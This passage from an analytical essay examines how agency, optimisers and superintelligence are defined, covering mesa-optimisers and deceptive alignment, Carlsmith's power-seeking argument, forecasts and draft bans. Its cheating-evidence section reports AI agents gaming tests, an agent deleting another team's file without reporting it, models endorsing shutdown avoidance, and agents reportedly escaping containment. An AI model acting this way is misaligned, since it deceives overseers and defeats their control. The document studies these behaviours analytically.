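
One reply is to count only simple utility functions that stay the same over time. Yudkowsky and Soares do this when they argue that no such function describes Aesop's fox, which jumps for the grapes but later turns them down. It also excludes the bottle cap's supposed goal, because stating that goal takes as long as describing what the bottle cap does. But this restriction weakens the theorem's support for the conclusion, because von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that a capable agent's utility function would be simple.

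A better reply is that the worry doesn't depend on the theorem. Developers have reasons to build systems that pursue goals, whether or not those systems maximise anything. A company that wants a factory built will pay more for a system that notices a late delivery and finds another supplier. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives three reasons to expect such systems that don't rely on utility maximisation: planning is useful for many tasks, training systems to plan may be the most efficient way to get good results, and the ability to plan may emerge as a by-product of training for something else.

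The danger therefore depends on what developers build, and Carlsmith also gives reasons why they might build systems that don't rely on planning. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and developers might avoid it because of the risks.

### Searching inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. They stress that being an optimiser depends on a system's internal structure and is "not a property of its input-output behavior".

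The bottle cap shows how this differs from a definition by effects. It keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than a random piece of plastic would, so someone who looked only at the result might credit it with a lot of optimisation power. Hubinger and colleagues credit the designer, who searched through possible shapes for one that worked, because the cap itself does no searching.

Whether a system meets the structural definition doesn't depend on its ability either. A phone app that compares routes and picks the quickest is an optimiser, though a very limited one. Block's table of replies would not be an optimiser even if it contained everything a superintelligence would type, because it never compares replies to see which would best achieve a goal.

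Training an AI system can involve two searches with different objectives. The training procedure searches for network settings that score well on the developers' objective. If the trained network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a "mesa-optimiser". The developers do not specify its objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

An agent that learns to reach the door of a maze illustrates the problem. Every door in training is red. The developers reward the agent for reaching doors, but "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn exactly the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, the agent may go skilfully to the red object. It can still find its way through mazes, but it is using that ability for something the developers didn't want.

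Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to natural selection, but they warn that the analogy won't survive close scrutiny.

Training might favour networks that search because ready-made habits are harder to supply when a system has to deal with many different situations. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model:

optimisation power per situation = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

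*P* is the total optimisation power of the training procedure, in bits, and *N* is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different response. The trained system contributes *x* bits by searching when it meets a situation. The training procedure uses *f*(*x*) bits to find a system that can search this well, and divides the rest among the situations to build ready-made habits for them.

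Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². Choosing the best value of *x* in each case gives these results:

| Situations | Bits from search | Bits from habits | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 |

Search hardly helps when a system faces two situations, but when it faces 2,000, a system that searches gets twenty times as many bits per situation as one that relies on habits. This suggests that a system able to do nearly everything is more likely than a specialist to be an optimiser. For the same reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training many narrow services, as Drexler proposes, might make optimisers less likely.

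The model probably exaggerates the pressure, because real situations overlap and one habit can serve many of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that several of the model's assumptions are questionable. They also note that a penalty on running time would favour habits, because searching takes time.

A system's abilities limit the damage it could do, whether or not it is an optimiser. But the structural definition matters for at least three other questions:

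- Will the system pursue the same goal in a new situation? The two maze agents could have identical records in training, so those records can't tell us which one we have. A test with a blue door could, if somebody thinks of it.
- Does it behave well because it shares the developers' aim, or because behaving well is useful for now? Hubinger and colleagues call the second case deceptive alignment. More tests may not help, because a system that recognises a test can pass it for either reason.
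- Could it start optimising for something even though its developers never intended to build an optimiser?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser, partly because nobody had a general and precise definition of one. They assumed that internal search leads to coherent goals, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for them. A network with thousands of well-tuned heuristics and no explicit objective might still work steadily towards something harmful, so a system wouldn't be safe just because it didn't meet the structural definition of an optimiser.

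### Ability, planning and awareness of power

Carlsmith uses a mixed definition, which combines a requirement about performance with two about how a system chooses its actions. The argument concerns systems that have all three of these properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
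- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world.

The first condition requires much less than superintelligence. A system that was the world's best hacker and strategist could meet it without being able to write a decent poem. Whether a system meets the condition also depends on the state of the world, because a skill that brings power today may bring less once everyone has machines that are good at it.

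Carlsmith's main example of planning is a person who decides to travel from New York to San Francisco, works out how, and goes. Carlsmith deliberately departs from Hubinger and colleagues by not requiring a system to have an explicit objective function to count as a planner. The system only has to do something close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. It can consist of many parts that don't plan individually, and it may have no objective until somebody gives it a task.

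AlphaGo counts as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. A forest fire doesn't, even though it spreads persistently and gets around many obstacles. Writing an excellent business plan doesn't make a language model a planner either. The model would have to choose its words to achieve some objective of its own, and it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether it did.

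The third condition excludes AlphaGo, which models nothing beyond the Go board. A strategically aware system could judge, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those judgements in its plans.

Carlsmith combines the conditions because power helps with almost any objective. A planner that understands this may have a reason to acquire power even if nobody asked it to. If it can also outperform people at strategy or hacking, it might succeed. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to evade the cleanup.

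Even this definition doesn't imply that a system will seek power. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build such systems before 2070, but about a 5% chance that their power-seeking would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith raised the second figure to more than 10% in 2022. The chance of catastrophe is much lower because it also depends on whether people would build and deploy these systems, what the systems would aim for, and whether people could correct them.

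The mixed definition suits this argument better than either ability or internal search alone, but it is harder to apply. Testers can see whether a system outperforms the best hackers more easily than they can tell whether it plans. Carlsmith was unsure even about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. He considers unclear concepts of agency one of the most likely reasons for such arguments to mislead.

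### Evidence from cheating

Current AI agents provide evidence about disposition, because testers can count how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety start-up launched in December 2026, includes a test of ordinary tasks that an agent can appear to complete by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the other three:

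| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. It was able to free up space, but it did so in a way that no sensible colleague would have wanted.

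The gap between the top three models and the bottom two doesn't by itself show that conduct is separate from ability, since abler models might cheat less. The tenfold difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is stronger evidence, because both are leading models. Small differences call for caution. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size can't explain why two models cheated more than half the time.

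A model can behave well in one respect and badly in another. Gray Swan also tests whether attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's models did best on this test. Attacks succeeded in only 2.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Eastmoney. But the Gemini 4 models cheated more often than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

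The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared cheating with ability more directly in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking, but only within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to go outside those limits, and more capable models were not consistently more or less likely to do so. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. AISI concludes that how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability", substantially affects cheating.

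Tests can also overstate a system's ability if it steals the answer instead of solving the problem, and understate it if the system does not try its best.

The clearest evidence that ability doesn't determine conduct comes from changing a model's circumstances without changing the model. Hoscilowicz gave language models 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves, and added a short instruction to the end of each prompt. When one version of Qwen3 was encouraged to preserve its ability to act, 81.69% of its answers proposed or endorsed such strategies. When it was instructed to be transparent and accept being overridden, only 2.82% did. These were written answers graded by another AI model, so they are weaker evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

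In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed what agents saw their teammates do in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, and no teammate had yet submitted anything, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it had been rejected and labeled as failed.

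The effect also carried over to new work. Among agents given a different problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating rate of one agent tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to what a thousand copies would do together, even though every copy has the same abilities.

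## How forecasts and draft laws set the threshold

Forecasters and legislators need a definition of superintelligence that somebody can apply on a particular date, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform human workers. It worded the question in two ways:

- When will machines, without human help, be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
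- When will machines, without human help, be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers?

The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group, cites this gap as a reason not to rely on expert opinion. Neither wording requires machines to be far better than people, so both describe something less than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

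An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both versions of the question were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Each researcher answered only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates.

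The gap probably comes from what the words bring to mind. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, such as translating a page. "Occupation" suggests a surgeon or a shop manager, whose work includes noticing problems nobody assigned them. The researchers who answered about occupations had also just considered several specific jobs, including one they expected machines to take over last. The survey also got very different answers when it asked how likely a milestone was by a given year instead of the year by which it would be 50% likely.

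### Would a company rather lose its people or its AIs?

The AI Futures Project, which is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of narrower milestones:

- An automated coder can do all the coding at a company building advanced AI, replacing its entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's AI research as well. Its "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, matches the best human researcher's.
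- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An ASI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The group makes its milestones about AI research easier to judge by asking which of two losses a company would rather accept. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly places the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

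This performance test doesn't need a list of tasks. A company only has to compare two totals, and the comparison can account for speed, cost and the number of copies without anyone deciding how to weigh them.

But AIs can pass the test while people are still useful. Suppose the best human researchers would make one unit of progress a month without AI, the AIs would make two without people, and both together would make five. The company would rather lose the people than the AIs, so the AIs pass, but firing the people would still cut its progress by 60%. The AI Futures Project's 2025 description was stricter, because it required the AI to make all human researchers "obsolete", which the AIs in this example don't do.

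The company's choice might also depend on more than ability. If managers thought their AIs would cheat when nobody was watching, they might keep the human researchers even though the AIs did better research. No company faces this choice, so observers have to guess what one would do. A company could get some evidence by running one project without AI and a similar one without people.

### Twice the gap between the best and the median

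The AI Futures Project's rule for ASI replaces "greatly" with a number:

ASI level = best human + 2 × (best human − median professional)

In chess, the best human rating is about 2837, and the best programs are rated about 3700. If the median professional is rated 2500, the best human is 337 points ahead, so an ASI would have to be twice that, or 674 points, above the best human. That puts the threshold at 3511, which the best programs easily pass. If the median professional is rated 2400, the threshold rises to 3711 and the best programs narrowly fail. The result therefore depends on who counts as a professional, even in a game with precise ratings.

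In chess, a rating gap means the same thing anywhere on the scale. A lead of 337 rating points gives the stronger player an expected score of 87%, and a lead of 674 gives 98%. This consistency is a reason to call the second gap twice the first. Most skills have no such scale, and the choice of scale can completely change how two gaps compare.

For example, suppose that the median professional takes eight hours to solve a certain kind of problem and the best human takes four. Here is how fast an ASI would have to be on three reasonable scales:

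| Scale | Median professional | Best human | ASI | Time per problem for the ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per problem | 8 | 4 | −4 | Impossible |
| Problems per eight-hour day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 hours |
| Times one has to double the median's speed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 hour |

All three scales rank the same people in the same order, but the size of the gaps between people differs from scale to scale, and the rule depends on that size. Tests with a maximum score cause a similar problem. If the median professional gets 70% on an exam and the best gets 95%, an ASI would need an impossible 145%.

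The rule could still be useful if forecasters named a scale for each field. Without a scale, "twice the gap" only looks more precise than "greatly". The AI Futures Project says that its model makes a very rough translation from ability at AI research to general ability, so its dates for ASI are much less certain than its dates for automated coding.

### Comparing forecasts

Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in November 2026. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for the superhuman AI researcher, and he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027. They give a top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before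 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
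|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Median 2116 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median January 2029 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
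| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The dates 2027 and 2040 refer to different things, so the 13-year gap between them isn't necessarily a disagreement. An AI that can do all of a company's research might not be able to do everyone else's job. The fairest comparison is between the two forecasts about outperforming experts. Erdil's probability is lower even though it allows an extra year, so these two do disagree, though part of the difference may come from Erdil's figure covering only an intelligence explosion.

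The AI Futures Project's wording also varies. In 2025, the project defined a top-expert-dominating AI as "at least as good" as top experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. The November update describes it both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work. Most white-collar workers are not top experts, so a system might replace them without reaching expert level. A system that beat top experts at all but a few tasks might still be unable to do some office jobs. Taken literally, "virtually all tasks" would also include physical work such as plumbing. The 35–65% forecast would probably differ between these definitions.

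None of the 2026 forecasts in the table is for ASI. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to ASI within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

### Why task length doesn't fix a threshold

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The horizon has grown rapidly, so forecasters can extend the trend, but they have to choose the horizon at which to stop.

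Lifland and colleagues call this a huge weakness. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Software engineers at an AI company may maintain the same code for years, and their work has no natural length.

Suppose a system has a horizon of one month and that the horizon doubles every four months. An automated coder would arrive in about 14 months if it needs to handle one-year tasks, and in about 28 months if it needs to handle ten-year tasks.

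Whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks matters even more. The AI Futures Project argues that some future system will outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. If the doubling time stays at four months, the horizon keeps growing but never becomes infinite. If doubling times start at four months and each is 10% shorter than the one before, they add up to 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite then. Forecasters who agree about all the data so far could therefore disagree about whether the threshold is 40 months away or unreachable.

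In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

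This date is much less sensitive to the threshold. Raising the uplift required for an automated coder from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, would add less than four months. Uncertainty about the current uplift matters more. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, though it thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey, the average was 4. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would delay the automated coder by almost two years.

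### "Virtually all tasks" in December 2026

Current systems have jagged ability, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude was far ahead by the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

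The same month, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. According to its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

Whether the robot result matters depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform their team of experts at virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which seems to include physical work. The AI Futures Project counts only cognitive tasks, so it could ignore a failure of balance or grip, but it would be harder to ignore one caused by bad planning. Testers would also need to know how well a person would do with the same robot and controls to tell how far below human level the model is.

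Writing software is a clearly cognitive test. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because a code change involves many steps. Suppose a change takes 20 steps and the AI can do each one without help 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the AI will finish 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of changes alone, and the other 88% will need a person for at least one step. At 99% per step, it would finish about 82% alone.

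The 20 steps are made up, but the calculation shows how a system could be good at nearly every task and still unable to do most of a job. This may be partly why, in 2023, the researchers gave a much later date for occupations than for tasks.

We can't tell from the 88% figure whether DeepMind would rather lose its engineers or its AI. People contribute to most changes, but AI writes most of the code, so losing either would set DeepMind back. Some of the steering may also be deciding what the software should do, and somebody would have to decide that however capable the AI was.

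Current systems don't meet a definition that requires superiority at virtually all tasks. A single result can't change that, even one as difficult as proving the Riemann hypothesis. They come closer if the definition leaves out physical work, but they would still need to work with much less human help.

### Match, exceed or greatly exceed

Some politicians use the word even more loosely than forecasters. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. That usage applies the word to all AI, including spam filters. People who want to ban superintelligence have tried to define it more specifically.

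In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined other prominent people in a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes their conditions for lifting the ban, which are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Existing systems don't meet this definition, which is close to Bostrom's.

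Sanders, an independent senator, and the Democratic representative Greg Casar proposed a ban with a much lower threshold. Their summary of 3 September 2026, by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI system that meets either of two conditions:

- In mental work, it can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or it "can easily be modified" so that it can.
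- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first condition probably covers existing systems. A system only has to match people, and the condition doesn't specify which people. GPT-6 Astra matched specialists across eleven areas of physics, and it can also write programs and hold conversations. If "human" means an ordinary adult, "a broad range" is easy to satisfy. A court might read the words more narrowly because the ban is supposed to be about superintelligence, but developers would be relying on that interpretation to avoid prison terms of up to 20 years. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

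The sponsors don't seem to want such a broad ban. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence, which leaves out systems that only match it.

The bill they introduced on 23 September appears to set a somewhat higher threshold. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. "Most" is a higher standard than "a broad range", and a system that only matches human performance no longer qualifies.

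But the meaning of "most" depends on what is counted. If half the tasks on a list come from software and mathematics, a system could beat people at most tasks while losing in most domains. The word "or" leaves unclear whether to count tasks or domains. Beating people by a tiny margin would also be enough, and the standard depends on which people the system is compared with. Today's best models probably outperform a typical adult on most written tests, but not the best expert in most professions.

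Another American bill uses nearly the same words to define a lower category of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The bill's text, as reproduced by the legislation-tracking website Bill Sponsor, defines AGI as having the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". One group of legislators might therefore ban as superintelligence a system that another group would call AGI.

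### What "can easily be modified" adds

Without the phrase "can easily be modified", a developer could avoid the ban by selling a deliberately restricted version of a system. The developer might switch off the system's memory or train it to answer badly in a few fields, and customers could then undo the change. The phrase prevents this, but it requires regulators to judge every system that someone could easily make from a given one.

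They would have to decide what counts as easy. Changing the harness seems easy, and it was enough to give GPT-6 Astra a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without retraining. Training the model further for a few thousand dollars might also be easy for a company but not for most individuals. A law could set a spending limit, such as 1% of the original training cost, and testers could then find out what a competent team could achieve within it.

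The ease of modifying a model also changes over time. A modification that takes a team of researchers a year today might take an AI researcher an afternoon in 2028. A model could therefore become an illegal superintelligence without changing, because somebody else had built a better tool for modifying it. This could be a serious problem when developers have already published a model's parameters, since nobody can recall every copy.

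### Bans based on power

The disempowerment condition in the Sanders-Casar proposal concerns one outcome, and doesn't compare the system with people or require it to be good at many things. It could therefore apply to a system that was brilliant at hacking and strategy but couldn't write a song. This fits the safety argument that a system can be dangerous without being superintelligent. The version of 23 September adds the destruction of humanity, which might also cover a specialised program for designing viruses.

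Whether a system qualifies depends on the rest of the world, as it does under Carlsmith's condition about advanced capability. The same system could fall below the threshold if computer security improved and rise above it again if a war broke out. Testing whether a system meets the threshold is also hard. Researchers can safely compare a model with people on a thousand tasks, but they can't let it try to overthrow a government, so they have to infer what it could do from smaller tests, such as attacks on simulated networks.

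The examples in the summary make the condition less clear. Overthrowing the US government would be an extreme achievement, but "undermining" it could be much easier. A persuasive chatbot that spread false rumours about an election might undermine the government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

The UK's proposed *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence entirely by power. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the UK's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

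This definition doesn't require a system to be better than humans, so it avoids the questions of which tasks to compare, by what margin, and with whom. But its verbs set very different thresholds. Neutralising an army would take enormous power, while criminals circumvent the police every day. A program that could only carry out a damaging cyberattack and evade detection might therefore qualify.

The bill's definition of an AI system also includes a small structural requirement that the system can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The ban would not cover Block's table of replies, however powerful its answers were, because its programmers had written every reply.

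Sobel has also promoted a separate amendment that would define superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Because this definition requires all three abilities, it is probably harder to meet than the bill's. Existing systems may already be able to escape human oversight. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. That incident did not upend international stability, so it would not meet the full definition.

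### Three conditions at once

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, combines performance with autonomy and self-modification. An artificial superintelligence must have, or be easy to modify so that it has, all of the following characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
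- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adapting.
- It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

Requiring all three should make this definition narrower than the first condition in the Sanders-Casar summary. The autonomy condition, for example, might exclude a system that acts only on request. But the self-modification requirement is weak. A system that can't modify itself still meets it if someone could easily change the system so that it potentially could, in ways that could plausibly get around human control. An AI agent that can write code and has access to its own settings might qualify.

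The vagueness does less harm here because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to help Congress judge how likely superintelligence is and to propose ways of preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. The fines of at least $1 million a day depend on a different definition, which covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Testers would also look for systems that deceive their operators or break rules people set for them, whether or not those systems are superintelligent.

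| Proposal | Tasks | Compared with | Margin | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Most domains or tasks | Humans | Match or exceed | Long autonomous operation and potential self-modification |
| October 2025 statement | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | "Significantly" | None |
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | A broad range | Humans | Match or exceed | None, but the ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself |
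| Sanders-Casar bill, as Stan describes it | Most domains or tasks | Humans | Exceed | None, but the ability to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself |
| British bill, 2026 | Not specified | The state's authorities | Able to defeat or evade them | Able to cause serious damage to national security |

None of these definitions specifies how much time or money each side gets. A regulator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether the model gets one attempt or a thousand.

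### Judging a system before it exists

A ban on developing superintelligence has to take effect before anyone can test the finished system, so the simplest threshold is a quantity that developers know in advance. Stan reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the figure in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A company can calculate the number of operations from its plans, and an inspector can check how many chips the company has.

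Training computation is only a rough guide to ability, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed limit on computation would then allow increasingly capable systems. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

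Another approach is to watch for abilities that are likely to appear before superintelligence. Casar says the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference matters because existing models already deceive people sometimes, so a ban on every system that can do so would cover systems far less capable than superintelligence.

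The British bill uses precursors the most. It names four skills: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only if the system can exercise it with little or no human direction. Trying to produce a "material improvement" in any of these would count as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. An improvement is material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase in that system's ability. The bill sets no minimum level of ability, so a small company that made its model noticeably better at hacking might break the law even if the model remained far behind the leading ones.

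The bill would also prohibit work on AI systems that carry out AI research to a substantial extent with "material autonomy", which is the route to superintelligence that the AI Futures Project is trying to forecast. A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. If people approve the aims and methods behind most of DeepMind's code changes in this way, much of its current use of AI might remain legal, but a superhuman AI researcher working alone would be prohibited.

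Inspectors could test existing systems without showing the developer the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. For a system that doesn't exist yet, officials would have to rely on predictions. According to Roll Call, the Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

Such predictions can be badly wrong. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, METR's estimate implied a factor of about 1.7. A department that approved training plans based on expected ability would sometimes get a much more capable system than it had approved. It could catch some of these mistakes by testing partly trained versions, and Sanders and Casar's summary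 calls for monitoring at every stage of a system's life.
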